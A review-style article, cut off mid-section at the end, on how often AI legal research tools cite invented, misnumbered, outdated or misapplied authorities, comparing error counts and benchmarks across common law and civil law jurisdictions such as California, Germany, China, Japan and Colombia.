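# Reliability and grounding of AI legal research tools in common law and civil law systems

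## How AI legal research tools work and how courts use cases, statutes and scholarship

AI legal research tools take a legal question in ordinary language and return a written answer that cites judgments, statutes and other legal texts. Some of the authorities they cite do not exist, and others do not support the answer or are no longer in force. This is usually called hallucination, which here means an answer that misstates the law or cites an authority that does not support it. Courts in several countries have sanctioned people who filed such citations.

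Two papers on legal AI are partly right about how common law and civil law systems differ, but both oversimplify the contrast. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, argues that hallucination matters more in common law countries, where past judgments bind the courts and citing a non-existent one can defeat a whole filing. *JuDGE* (2025), a Chinese test of machine-written judgments, assumes that the validity of a ruling in civil law countries depends on its statutory citations.

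### From the question to the linked citation

Suppose a tenant in Sacramento moved out five weeks ago. The landlord has not returned any of the deposit or explained why, and now wants to keep part of it for a damaged floor. A lawyer asks an AI research tool whether the landlord can still do that.

A closed-book chatbot, which has no search or documents to draw on, answers only from what it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this weakness with dates. A model has plenty of training data on the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the famous school desegregation judgment. It may have almost none on an obscure case, but it can still produce a plausible year. It can produce plausible section numbers and case names in the same way.

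Most legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead: the system first searches a document collection, and a language model then writes the answer from what the search found. (Many general chatbots now search the web as well, so "closed-book" describes a way of running a model and not a class of product.)

In the basic design that Corbo describes, the developer prepares the collection before anyone asks a question by converting it to plain text, cutting it into short passages and storing each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cutting can separate parts of a rule that only make sense together. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution, where one sub-item names only "religious entities and temples of any cult". The prohibition that protects them and the public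 bodies it binds appear higher up in the article, so a passage containing only the sub-item does not state a rule.

Many systems have a language model rewrite or expand the user's question before searching. *LexPath* (2026), a system for finding statute articles, has the model write a short legal analysis and takes extra search terms from it. That analysis can contain wrong, outdated or non-existent articles, so an invented provision may enter the process before the tool retrieves any documents. *LexPath* limits the effect of such errors by adding the terms to the original question instead of replacing it, and by running a second search without them.

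The search usually picks the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. This is a problem for the Sacramento lawyer because California's statute uses the word "security" for what is usually called a deposit, while other states' deposit laws and older versions of California's own read much like the text the lawyer needs. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law depends on place and date as well as wording. De Martim goes further and argues that no better measure of similarity will fix this, because similarity of meaning doesn't show whether a rule was in force. His paper is a theoretical survey and doesn't test systems against each other, but this part of the argument doesn't really need a measurement.

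A ranking step re-sorts the results and passes only the top few to the model that writes the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a failure at this step. The question was which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found both defendants' sentences, but the ranking step dropped the eight-year one, and the system named the defendant with four years. Such failures may not be common in statute search. In *LexPath*, re-ranking pushed the right article out of the top five in 1.1% to 2.3% of the queries where it had been there, depending on the test set.

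A model can make errors in drafting even when the search has retrieved the right passages. Magesh and colleagues warn that it may favor a general rule it saw often in training over a special rule in the retrieved text. It may also misstate a source to fit the question. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, records an answer that attributed a judgment of the Supreme Court of British Columbia to the courts of Yukon because the user had asked about Yukon. Another answer cited Alberta's human rights Act as a "Code".

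*The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025) reports how its developers classified the errors of their conversational legal system: 32% came from misread questions, 28% from provisions the search missed and 40% from drafting. The drafting figure overstates the legal problem, since it includes answers that were legally accurate but missed the user's concern or formatted a citation badly. A better search engine alone would not have fixed the 72% of errors that arose outside the search, though the breakdown will differ for other systems.

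Finally, the tool attaches links. A working link proves that a document exists, but not grounding, which means that the cited source supports the statement. Magesh and colleagues show an answer from Lexis+ AI, made by the publisher LexisNexis, that set out the constitutional test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The link went to a different judgment, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey* and which no court had overturned, so anyone who clicked would have found a genuine case on the right subject.

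de Martim thinks this is the general pattern: search has changed the shape of the errors, from wholesale invention towards real documents that are out of date or out of context. If so, checking that a citation exists catches less than it used to.

Newer products repeat the cycle. According to Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like*, the company's tool draws up a research plan, follows it step by step, revises it when early results require it, and logs the sources it consulted. This is the vendor's own description, and it includes no error rate. Extra rounds of searching give a system more chances to find a judgment it missed, but they also produce more intermediate text in which mistakes can occur.

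### Binding precedent and the citator

In common law countries such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, a higher court's judgment binds the courts below it. Strictly, only the holding, the rule the court needed to decide the case, is binding. The rest of the judgment can be persuasive. A later court may distinguish a precedent by showing that the facts before it differ in a way that matters, and a sufficiently senior court may overrule it.

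Because a single judgment can establish a rule and a later one can overturn it, lawyers check a case's later history in a citator, a service that tracks whether courts have overruled a judgment and whether a legislature has amended a provision. *Citation Data of Czech Apex Courts* (2020) mentions that American lawyers have used Shepard's Citations since 1873. Shepard's main rival, KeyCite, belongs to Thomson Reuters, whose editors put red and yellow flags on cases that later courts have overruled or treated negatively. The company's research tool takes these flags into account.

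A flag applies to a judgment, though, and the error in the *Reynolds* answer came from a case that the cited case had described. For roughly this situation, KeyCite has a separate AI feature that marks points of law that may rest on an overruled decision.

### Codes, settled case law and scholarly commentary

In civil law countries such as France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, a legal argument normally starts from a code or statute. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges from laying down general rules when deciding a case. A German trial judge may in principle depart from decisions of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), the country's highest court for civil and criminal matters. Decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court are an exception because a statute makes them binding on every German court and authority.

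In practice, civil law judges seldom depart from settled case law, a consistent line of judgments that carries great weight although no single one of them is binding. Both settled case law and binding precedent are familiar in Louisiana, which has a civil law heritage within a common law country. Its Supreme Court has explained that a single decision can establish a binding precedent, while settled case law requires a series of decisions that agree.

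Scholarly writing is the other large body of material. It consists of treatises, journal articles and, especially in Germany, commentaries that go through a code article by article and collect the judgments and opinions on each. Civil lawyers call this writing "doctrine", which confuses English speakers, for whom a doctrine is a legal rule.

In *The Reasons Highest Courts Give*, Spamann, Kunstreich and colleagues (2026) counted the cases, statutes and literature cited in contract judgments of the highest courts of England, France and Germany, sampling 40 opinions per country from the 1880s and from 2007–16. England and Germany differed only in degree, while France was the outlier. Most German opinions already cited and distinguished precedent in the 1880s. An earlier version of the study, published under the same title by Kunstreich, Lieberknecht and Nemeczek (2024), found that by the 2000s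 German judges cited precedent as frequently as English judges but engaged with it less closely. Only the modern German court used scholarly literature extensively, a difference from England that did not exist in the nineteenth century.

The study's sample is small and covers only contract cases in top courts. *New Empirical Study in Comparative Law* (Lieberknecht, 2026), written by one of the study's authors, calls the result a challenge to the usual beliefs and not a refutation, which seems right. *Civil V. Common Law* (Spamann, 2024) goes further and argues that few rules differ systematically between the two families. Even on the cautious reading, a test of an AI tool on German law is weak evidence of how it performs on French law, although both count as civil law.

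Citation formats do differ visibly. English and American cases go by the names of the parties. German courts do not disclose those names, so lawyers identify a judgment by court, date and docket number, or by its page in a printed series. Siems (2007), in *The Adjudication of the German Federal Supreme Court (BGH)*, analysed 27,562 of the court's decisions from 1951 to 2006 and describes two other habits. German courts usually cite the latest in a line of similar decisions and add "with further references", which makes citations difficult for software to handle because most of the supporting judgments are not named at the point of citation. German lawyers also often appeal to "the predominant view", meaning broad agreement among courts and scholars. This is difficult for software too, since no single linked document can confirm a claim about a whole literature.

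### The court knows the law

Under the civil law maxim *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"), the parties supply the facts and the court must find and apply the right rules itself, even if no one has pleaded them. Foreign law is the usual exception; in Germany, for example, a court may ask for proof of it. Under this principle, a false citation in a lawyer's brief should do limited harm because the judge has to look up the law anyway.

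A common law judge relies more on the two sides to put the authorities before the court, but this difference too is one of degree. American courts may apply a rule that neither party raised, and busy German judges also read the briefs. The maxim assigns a duty to judges, but it doesn't show whether they catch more false citations where that duty exists.

### A tenant's deposit in California and in Germany

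The Sacramento lawyer starts with California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872. Section 1950.5 gives the landlord 21 days after the tenant leaves to return the deposit or itemise the deductions, and a landlord who keeps the money in bad faith risks a penalty of up to twice the deposit. The section does not settle what a landlord who misses the deadline in good faith may still claim, so the lawyer also needs *Granberry v. Islay Investments*, a 1995 judgment of the California Supreme Court. It held that such a landlord must return the whole deposit, but can still claim for the damage in court and set that sum off against what the tenant is owed. A tool that found only the statute could easily give the lawyer the wrong answer that the landlord could no longer claim for the damage.

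If the flat were in Munich, the lawyer would also begin with a code. Section 551 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB) caps the deposit at three months' rent and requires the landlord to keep it separate from his own assets. It sets no deadline for returning the deposit, so the courts have given the landlord a reasonable time to work out what the tenant owes. Under a 2006 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), he may also hold back a reasonable part for utility costs not yet billed. Section 548 gives the landlord six months to claim for damage, including damage to the floor. In 2024, however, the BGH relied on section 215 to allow a landlord to set off an older damage claim against the deposit.

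| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Civ. Code, § 1950.5 | §§ 215, 548, 551 BGB |
| Judgments | *Granberry v. Islay Investments* (1995) 9 Cal.4th 738 | BGH, 18 January 2006, VIII ZR 71/05; BGH, 10 July 2024, VIII ZR 184/23 |
| Scholarship | A practice guide, if anything | A commentary on § 551, such as Schmidt-Futterer, *Mietrecht* |

The common law lawyer can find the deadline as a number in a statute, while the civil law lawyer has to rely on judgments, which is the reverse of the textbook contrast. The German docket numbers are also easy to imitate. "VIII ZR 71/05" means the eighth civil panel, an appeal on points of law, case 71 of 2005, and anyone who knows the pattern can write a plausible one. Statutory citations can be just as intricate. Pünder and Coupette (2025) observe in *The Power of Network Pluralism* that legal professionals expect references to a specific paragraph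 or sentence within a section, so a citation may name the right section and still point to the wrong rule.

### What the risk might follow

If the risk depends on the legal system, answers about California and Germany should fail in different ways, whatever type of source the lawyer cites. If it depends on the type of source, invented California judgments and invented BGH judgments are the same problem, and wrong section numbers are a separate problem that both jurisdictions share. The risk may instead depend on exposure, meaning how much text about an authority was in the model's training data. In that case, a much-discussed provision like section 551 should be fairly safe and a little-cited judgment should be risky in any jurisdiction.

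Some evidence already supports the exposure explanation. Corbo summarises closed-book tests that Matthew Dahl and colleagues published in 2024, in which four models answered questions about American federal cases. The models made fewer errors on prominent cases than on obscure ones, and had more trouble with local trial courts than with the Supreme Court. Every item was an American judgment, so neither the legal system nor the type of source can explain the difference. However, the models did badly on the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential court at its level. The models also dated from around 2023 and worked without search.

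Comparing an American test with a German one cannot show what causes a difference in results, because the legal system, the mix of sources, the language and probably the amount of training text all differ. It is more informative to compare how tools handle different sources within one country, such as statute sections and judgments, or famous judgments and rarely cited ones.

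## Five kinds of error in a legal answer and how error rates are counted

Whether errors follow the legal system, the type of source or exposure is a question about counts, and published counts differ in what they treat as an error. A tool that makes up a judgment and a tool that relies on a repealed article have both hallucinated, but a study that looks for one of these mistakes will usually miss the other. An answer can go wrong about an authority in five ways:

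| Error | Judgment | Code article |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist | Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260 |
| Wrong number or paragraph | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Article 142, paragraph 2, in place of paragraph 1 |
| Misapplied authority | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule on identifying defamatory words that is not in the judgment | Article 1062 of the Chinese Civil Code, for joint marital debts, when it governs joint marital property |
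| Version error | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law after 2022 | Article 135 of China's General Principles of the Civil Law, for a two-year limitation period that became three years in 2017 |
| Wrong rank or jurisdiction | A California trial court's order, as controlling law in British Columbia | Section 551 of the German Civil Code, for a flat in Vienna |

*Graham*, *Tinch* and *Blackwell* come from American court filings discussed in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). Articles 1300, 142 and 1062 are examples from *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on Chinese law.

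An invented authority is the easiest error to catch because a search of a complete list of judgments or articles finds nothing. A search for a wrong number finds a real authority, but a different one. The number in the *Tinch* citation, for example, belongs to an unrelated federal case from New York. Citing the wrong paragraph of an article can change the rule. In the Chinese Civil Code, the first paragraph of Article 142 governs how courts interpret a declaration made to another person, such as an offer, while the second covers declarations made to nobody in particular, such as a will.

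The distinction between inventing a provision and misnumbering a real one is partly a convention, because nobody can tell whether a model that cites Article 1300 made up a rule or got the number of a real one wrong. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, treats both as invention. Of 19,815 invented citations from 33 models answering closed-book, 16,209 named a law that does not exist and 3,606 cited a non-existent section of a real law. Two related models produced most of the citations to non-existent laws, so the proportions would be quite different without them.

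Finding a misapplied authority requires reading the cited judgment. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a real filing. The filing gave the correct volume and page for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a well-known judgment on electronic evidence, but quoted a passage on the lawyer's duty to supervise that does not appear in it. The passage resembles principles from other rulings in the same litigation.

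A careful reader can miss a version error, because the old text does support the statement. A version error can also be hard to tell from an invented citation. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) describes a model that cited Article 261 of Ukraine's Labour Code. The code runs to Article 265, but no edition in the legislation register he used contained Article 261. He suspected a repeal, but couldn't rule out that the model had invented the article or that the register was incomplete.

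An error of rank occurs when an answer relies on a real source but gives it more legal force than it has. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a local regulation used to override a higher-ranking statute.

These categories overlap, and other researchers use different ones. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists five errors for Chinese statutes: a wrong law name, a wrong number, an invented provision, an irrelevant provision and advice that contradicts the law. The list omits repealed law and rank. Zhou and colleagues have classes for rank and for wrong paragraphs, but none for version errors. If an answer gives the general limitation period as two years, they therefore classify it as a mistake about time limits, although the model may have learned the pre-2017 law.

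*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) distinguishes between misreading a document the model was given and contradicting the law outside it. The distinction helps a developer find the cause of an error. But a tool can reproduce its documents faithfully and still make a version error if the documents are out of date.

### Legal warrant

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that researchers should ask whether each claim in a legal answer has "legal warrant", instead of treating legal hallucination as a matter of false facts or bad citations. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a context that includes the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current on that date and have the status the answer gives it.

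In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists, is in force and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. However, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so a person who asks on day 40 might give up an appeal that is still open.

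This is a misapplied authority in the five-part classification, because the rule supports a statement about ordinary cases but not the statement about this one. Warrant mainly adds a more exact idea of support. It also includes a standard for how a tool should respond when support is missing, which may mean narrowing the answer, asking for a fact, correcting a false premise or declining. A blanket refusal fails this standard if a narrower answer was available.

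A harder question, also on their list, is whether the deadline for bankruptcy appeals in Bankruptcy Rule 8002 is "jurisdictional". If it is, a court must dismiss a late appeal even when the other side never objects. The text of the rule doesn't settle this, and federal appeals courts have disagreed. The Third Circuit treated the deadline as jurisdictional in *In re Caterbone* (2011), and the Sixth Circuit held in *In re Tennial* (2020) that it is not. In 2021, a tool could correctly tell a lawyer in Pennsylvania that the deadline was jurisdictional and cite *Caterbone*, but the same answer would have been wrong in Ohio. Where no controlling court had ruled, the correct label would have been "unsettled", and a good answer would have reported the split.

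The concept fits that case well, but the Munich case is harder. The BGH's 2006 judgment on deposits and utility costs does not bind the trial courts there, though they usually follow it. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that labels such as "controlling" and "persuasive" belong to the common law, and they want each legal system to have its own list of source types, with the rank, binding force and role of each. An answer could then describe the judgment as one that courts normally follow. But no fixed number of consistent judgments makes case law settled, so two careful lawyers may disagree about whether there are enough.

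One objection is that experts disagree too much about support for anyone to reproduce such labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that annotators should record the disagreement, and that a tool should score higher for reporting a conflict and lower for presenting a contested argument as settled. This works for open questions of law, but it helps less when the law is clear and lawyers disagree about whether a given passage is enough to support a given sentence.

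There is a little evidence on how often that happens. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience whether citations supported the statements attached to them. All three agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. This is encouraging, but twenty citations is a very small sample. Verma also created the bad citations by substituting another case or page, which probably made them easier to agree on than real borderline citations. The analysts also only had to answer yes or no, whereas the warrant scheme has seven labels for support.

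Taranukhin and Shwartz's pilot can't settle the matter because it consists of 18 short answers that they wrote themselves. They acknowledge that their work would be less urgent if warrant labels rarely changed which systems looked reliable.

### Citation-level and answer-level rates

Even with an agreed definition of an error, there are two common ways to count. The citation-level rate is the share of citations that are wrong. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. If each citation is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with *n* citations contains at least one error is

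1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 3% of citations are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer with 20 citations contains at least one wrong citation is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The chance is 14% with five citations and 78% with fifty. To get it down to 5% at 20 citations per answer, a vendor would need to reduce the share of wrong citations to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

The 46% figure assumes that errors occur independently of one another. If all the errors fell in answers where every citation was wrong, 3% of answers would contain an error. If no answer contained more than one error, 60% of answers would contain one.

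Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, published figures that allow a check. They tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the civil code of Luxembourg. They counted factual claims instead of citations, but the arithmetic is the same:

| System and source | Unsupported claims | Claims per answer | Predicted answers with an error | Observed |
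|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, civil code | 17.9% | 6.1 | 70% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5, GDPR | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |

Both systems used the same keyword search. The formula was fairly close where errors were rare but overestimated where they were common, partly because errors clustered and answers varied in length. It therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for a good tool.

The choice of unit can also change which system looks better. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 had errors in 1.5% of its claims, compared with 3.4% for Mixtral, an older open model using the same search. Yet both had an error in 20.1% of their answers, because GPT-5 made more claims per answer (17.9, compared with 10.1 for Mixtral). A lawyer who intends to check every claim would prefer GPT-5, which gives more usable material for each error. Someone who won't check anything has little reason to prefer either system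 on this measure.

### Legal agents on Chinese law

Zhou and colleagues report the highest answer-level error rates. They put 3,414 questions to 18 agents, which are systems that plan, search and reason in several steps. Fifteen of the agents combined one of five general models with one of three ways of organising the work, and could use 14 tools for tasks such as finding statutes and checking their text. The other three were smaller models built for legal search.

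The questions came from existing Chinese test sets and recent judicial examinations. To make the closed-ended part hard, Zhou and colleagues had six models try each question four times and kept only the questions that all 24 attempts got wrong. Legal experts checked the reference answers and the marking checklists. A language model then assessed every run, including the intermediate steps, against 27 classes of error, of which 19 concern law and facts and 8 concern the agent's procedure.

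The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0% of runs, and the worst, which used a small Qwen model, did so in 98.7%. Among runs that reached the right answer to a closed-ended question, an average of 68% still contained a legal error. Errors also clustered, with wrong time limits and wrong routes of appeal appearing together 2.8 times as often as expected by chance.

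Only four of the 27 error classes concern authorities, so the 89% is not a rate of bad citations. The other classes include overlooked facts and skipped steps. An "at least one error" measure also magnifies the mistakes of the judge, which disagreed with human experts on about 13% of its decisions. If the judge wrongly reported an error on 5% of checks, and each run had 20 independent checks, it would flag 64% of flawless runs.

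False alarms don't fully explain the result. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of applicable error classes that each agent triggered. For legal errors, the lowest share was 26%, well above what false alarms at that rate could produce. The agents did make many mistakes, but the questions were chosen because models fail them, so a law firm can't treat the 89% as a forecast for its own work.

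### Which rates can be compared

Even a count of invented citations depends on the list that the researcher checks them against. Ovcharov checked the articles cited in 400 answers to Ukrainian legal questions against an index of provisions that courts had cited. With an early, thin version of the index, 15% to 21% of citations seemed to be invented, depending on the model. With a much fuller version ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. He also traced 54 citations that the thin index had rejected in a separate RAG system's answers, and all 54 articles existed.

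Ovcharov's higher figures could not independently confirm the Stanford product study by Magesh and colleagues, although he notes that they had seemed to. This is because the Stanford study counts whole answers, and an answer fails if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it.

Other published rates are just as far apart in what they measure:

| Study | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
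|---|---|---|---|
| *NitiBench+* | Statute citation | No such law or section | Claude Fable 5.1: 0 of 6,157 |
| Liu and colleagues | Case citation | No such case, or name and number do not match | GPT-5.1: 6.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Statute citation | Name, number or content is wrong | GPT-4o: 84% |
| Das and colleagues | Answer | At least one unsupported claim | 8.3% to 48.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agent run | At least one of 27 kinds of error | 89.0% to 98.7% |

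The top two rows come from different models and different tasks, so they do not prove that American judgments are riskier than Thai statutes. Liu and colleagues asked for whole legal documents. Their 6.6% is also a minimum, because they did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments.

Two rates are comparable if the researchers looked for the same error, used the same unit, checked against equally complete lists and ran similar models on similar questions, with search in both studies or closed-book in both. No two studies in the table meet all these conditions. Comparisons within a single study are much safer. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), for example, an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent in the models' answers and flagged 14.8% of the laws and 66.9% of the precedents. The models, exam and marking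 procedure were the same for both, so the gap is evidence about the two types of source.

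## Invented and misapplied authorities: judgments compared with code articles

The gap between laws and precedents in the Japanese bar exam test is what one would expect if language models remember codes better than judgments. The argument for expecting it runs like this:

1. A code is a short, numbered text, and courts, textbooks and websites repeat its articles all the time.
2. Judgments are far more numerous, and hardly anyone mentions most of them again.
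3. A model can reproduce a citation exactly only if the citation appeared often enough in its training data.
4. A model that doesn't remember the right citation usually writes a plausible one instead of stopping.

If all of this is true, a closed-book model should get judgments wrong more often than code articles in every country. The legal system would matter only indirectly, because lawyers in some countries need to cite more judgments than lawyers in others.

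### Memory and guessing

Experiments support the need for repetition. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training an open model called Pythia on data that included chosen passages. The model learned to recite the passages word for word only after a fair amount of repetition. Versions of Pythia that had already trained for longer memorised them more easily, so newer models may well need fewer repetitions to learn a citation.

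There is also good evidence that models guess. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used CaseHOLD, an older test built from American judgments. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, and the model must pick the cited case's holding from five options. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. The six ordinary language models in the test still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions.

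Demir takes the explanation from Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that training and evaluation reward guessing. A test that scores only accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes gives that answer. Legal tests can further encourage guessing. The instructions in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, tell the model to cite provisions down to the paragraph and sentence, to speak with authority, and not to suggest that the user look anything up.

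The statements about codes and judgments need more qualification, because a code is short but a country's legislation as a whole isn't. The Chinese Civil Code has 1,260 articles, whereas the Thai collection used for *NitiBench+* contains 106,041 statute sections. The same project examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, so judgments there outnumber sections by only about three to two. If Thai sections are easier to remember, it must be mainly because courts and commentators cite the same ones repeatedly, so a section of a rarely used act may be as obscure as a trial judgment.

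Models also reproduce some major statutes poorly. *CLaw* (2025) tested how well models recall Chinese legislation, and the best model reached 58.8% accuracy at the level of the article. Some answers mixed in text from other articles, made small changes that altered the legal meaning, or contained provisions that do not exist. The four best models all came from Chinese developers, and every foreign model scored below the fourth model's 24.1%. All the models were tested on the same statutes, so the differences must come from the models, and a likely cause is the amount of Chinese legal text in their training data.

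### Why a wrong article number looks right

Even if the argument about memory is right, statutes may not be safer than judgments. The Chinese Civil Code has articles numbered from 1 to 1,260, so a model that guesses a number in that range will never invent an article, but it will nearly always cite the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues' list of errors includes a citation to "Article 1300", which is easy to spot because the number is too high. Their other example, Article 1062 cited for joint marital debts, is harder to spot because the article exists.

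A false American case citation is easier to catch because the parties' names, volume and page, court and year all have to agree. Anyone who looks up the number in a mismatched citation like *Tinch* sees the wrong name at once. To check a code article, the reader has to compare its text with the claim. German judgments are somewhere in between, because a guessed docket number will often belong to a real appeal, but the date and court still have to match.

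Models therefore almost inevitably invent judgments more often than code articles. A more interesting question is whether they also make more errors with judgments than with code articles when the count of errors includes real provisions cited for the wrong rule.

### Precedents and laws in the Japanese bar exam

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* comes closest to answering this question. Three models each wrote essays on 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams under three different prompts, producing 189 answers. The annotator, a law school graduate, counted a mention of an authority as false if its name or number did not match a real one, or if a quotation contradicted the original.

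| | Mentions | False | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |
| Laws | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |

The test could exaggerate the contrast because OpenAI's o3 made 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones, so the figure for precedents may partly reflect one model's behavior. However, no model had an overall error rate above 34.7% under any prompt, so the mix of models could not by itself produce a rate of 66.9%.

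The other feature is that a third of the answers came from prompts that included the text of relevant statutes, which would have prevented errors about laws more than errors about precedents. By a rough estimate from the published totals, at most about 23% of the laws mentioned in the remaining answers were false, even on the least favourable assumptions about how the errors were distributed. Neither feature can explain a gap this large.

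The definition of a false mention is a more serious problem. If an answer cited a real article only by its number and applied it to a situation it doesn't govern, the annotator may well have accepted it. That is the kind of error to expect if the objection about article numbers is right. The 14.8% may therefore be too low, although the true rate would have to be much higher to close the gap. A single annotator also made all the decisions, and nobody measured whether a second lawyer would have agreed.

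These error rates are dated, since the models tested were Claude 3 Opus from February 2024, GPT-4o from November 2024 and o3 from April 2025. About 30% of the mentions by o3, the newest model, were false, compared with 11% for each of the others. Without example answers or statutes in the prompt, o3 made about 32 mentions per answer and GPT-4o only five. A model that cites so many more authorities probably has to include some it recalls less reliably.

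The contrast between judgments and code articles will probably persist even as these percentages change. It appeared within a single civil law country, so a difference between legal systems cannot be the cause. The study can't show whether judgments are inherently harder for the tools or harder only because the training data mentions each one less often.

### Real provisions for the wrong rule in Colombia

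The objection about article numbers gets strong support from Colombia, another civil law country. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models, all closed-book. For 350 of the questions that required a written answer, an automatic judge classified every cited norm that had a number, such as "Article 23 of the Constitution" or "Law 1755 of 2015". There were 5,140 of these citations:

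| Result | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real norm that does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Norm that does not exist | 1.6% |

For each invented norm, the models misapplied about 28 real ones. Software that only checked whether the cited norms exist would have passed more than 98% of the citations, nearly half of them wrong. (Such checks have their own problem with incomplete lists, as Ovcharov found in Ukraine.)

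Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B got 23.1%. Weak models invented authorities most often, at rates of 5.8% for Amazon's Nova Lite and 4.9% for Nemotron. The study doesn't report legislation and court rulings separately, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the Japanese gap.

The models did worst on questions that asked for one exact fact. Of the ten hardest written questions, seven required only recall. Three asked which judge had written a particular ruling of the Constitutional Court, and four asked which article of Colombia's 2022 conciliation statute covered a given matter, such as the requirements for becoming a conciliator (Article 28). The question about conciliators did not name the statute. The 15 models' answers to it averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the expert's answer.

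This is partly because many of these authorities are recent. The hardest question concerned a 2025 ruling, which some of the models could not have seen in training. But one of the three rulings dates from 2003, and the models averaged only 0.07 on that question. Scoring also matters, because a short answer that misses the one required fact gets little credit for anything else.

The main reason is probably that a model can piece together what a rule says from many texts that discuss it in different words, but cannot work out an article number or a judge's name that way. The models' average scores fit this explanation, at 0.51 on distinguishing legal concepts, 0.28 on whether a norm exists and 0.24 on which judge decided a case. However, models also scored around 0.3 on some questions that required a good deal of reasoning, so exact recall was not their only weakness.

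The conciliation statute is a counterexample to the simple version of the argument about memory. Although it is legislation with numbered articles, the models recalled it about as poorly as they recalled which judges wrote individual rulings. Models don't recall a rule much better just because it is in a statute if few people have written about it.

#### How people checked the automatic judge

The Colombian study used a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge the answers, and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. A legal expert and two students reviewed 323 of these decisions without seeing GPT-5.4's verdict or the name of the model that had written the answer. The students looked up each cited norm. Where an answer cited a norm, the humans and GPT-5.4 agreed in 91% of cases on whether it contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, GPT-5.4 had missed an error,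 so the share of bad citations was, if anything, higher than it reported.

Its citation results are more trustworthy than its ratings of overall quality. It rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the humans rated 41.8% as useful.

GPT-5.4 also had the best citation score, which raises the suspicion that it favoured itself. Manrique and colleagues found the opposite for overall quality, where it marked its own answers down more harshly than most others. Some doubt about the 90.3% remains, because a model that misremembers an article when writing an answer may misremember it in the same way when judging one, and the human sample contained only about 21 answers per model.

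### Statutes in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

If misapplied provisions were a civil law problem, models should misapply fewer of them in common law cities. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on the law of three such cities, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The researchers took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit posts, removed any sign of where the writer lived, and asked the models to solve each problem for each city. The models had to name a law, down to the section, and summarise it. Each model answered every question ten times, and two lawyers checked the most frequent answer against the text of the law.

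Although all three cities are in common law countries, 88.5% of the answers referred to legislation and only 1.4% to case law. Only 0.5% of the answers named a statute that did not exist, not counting those that cited nonexistent sections of real statutes, but 54% of the answers contained an error.

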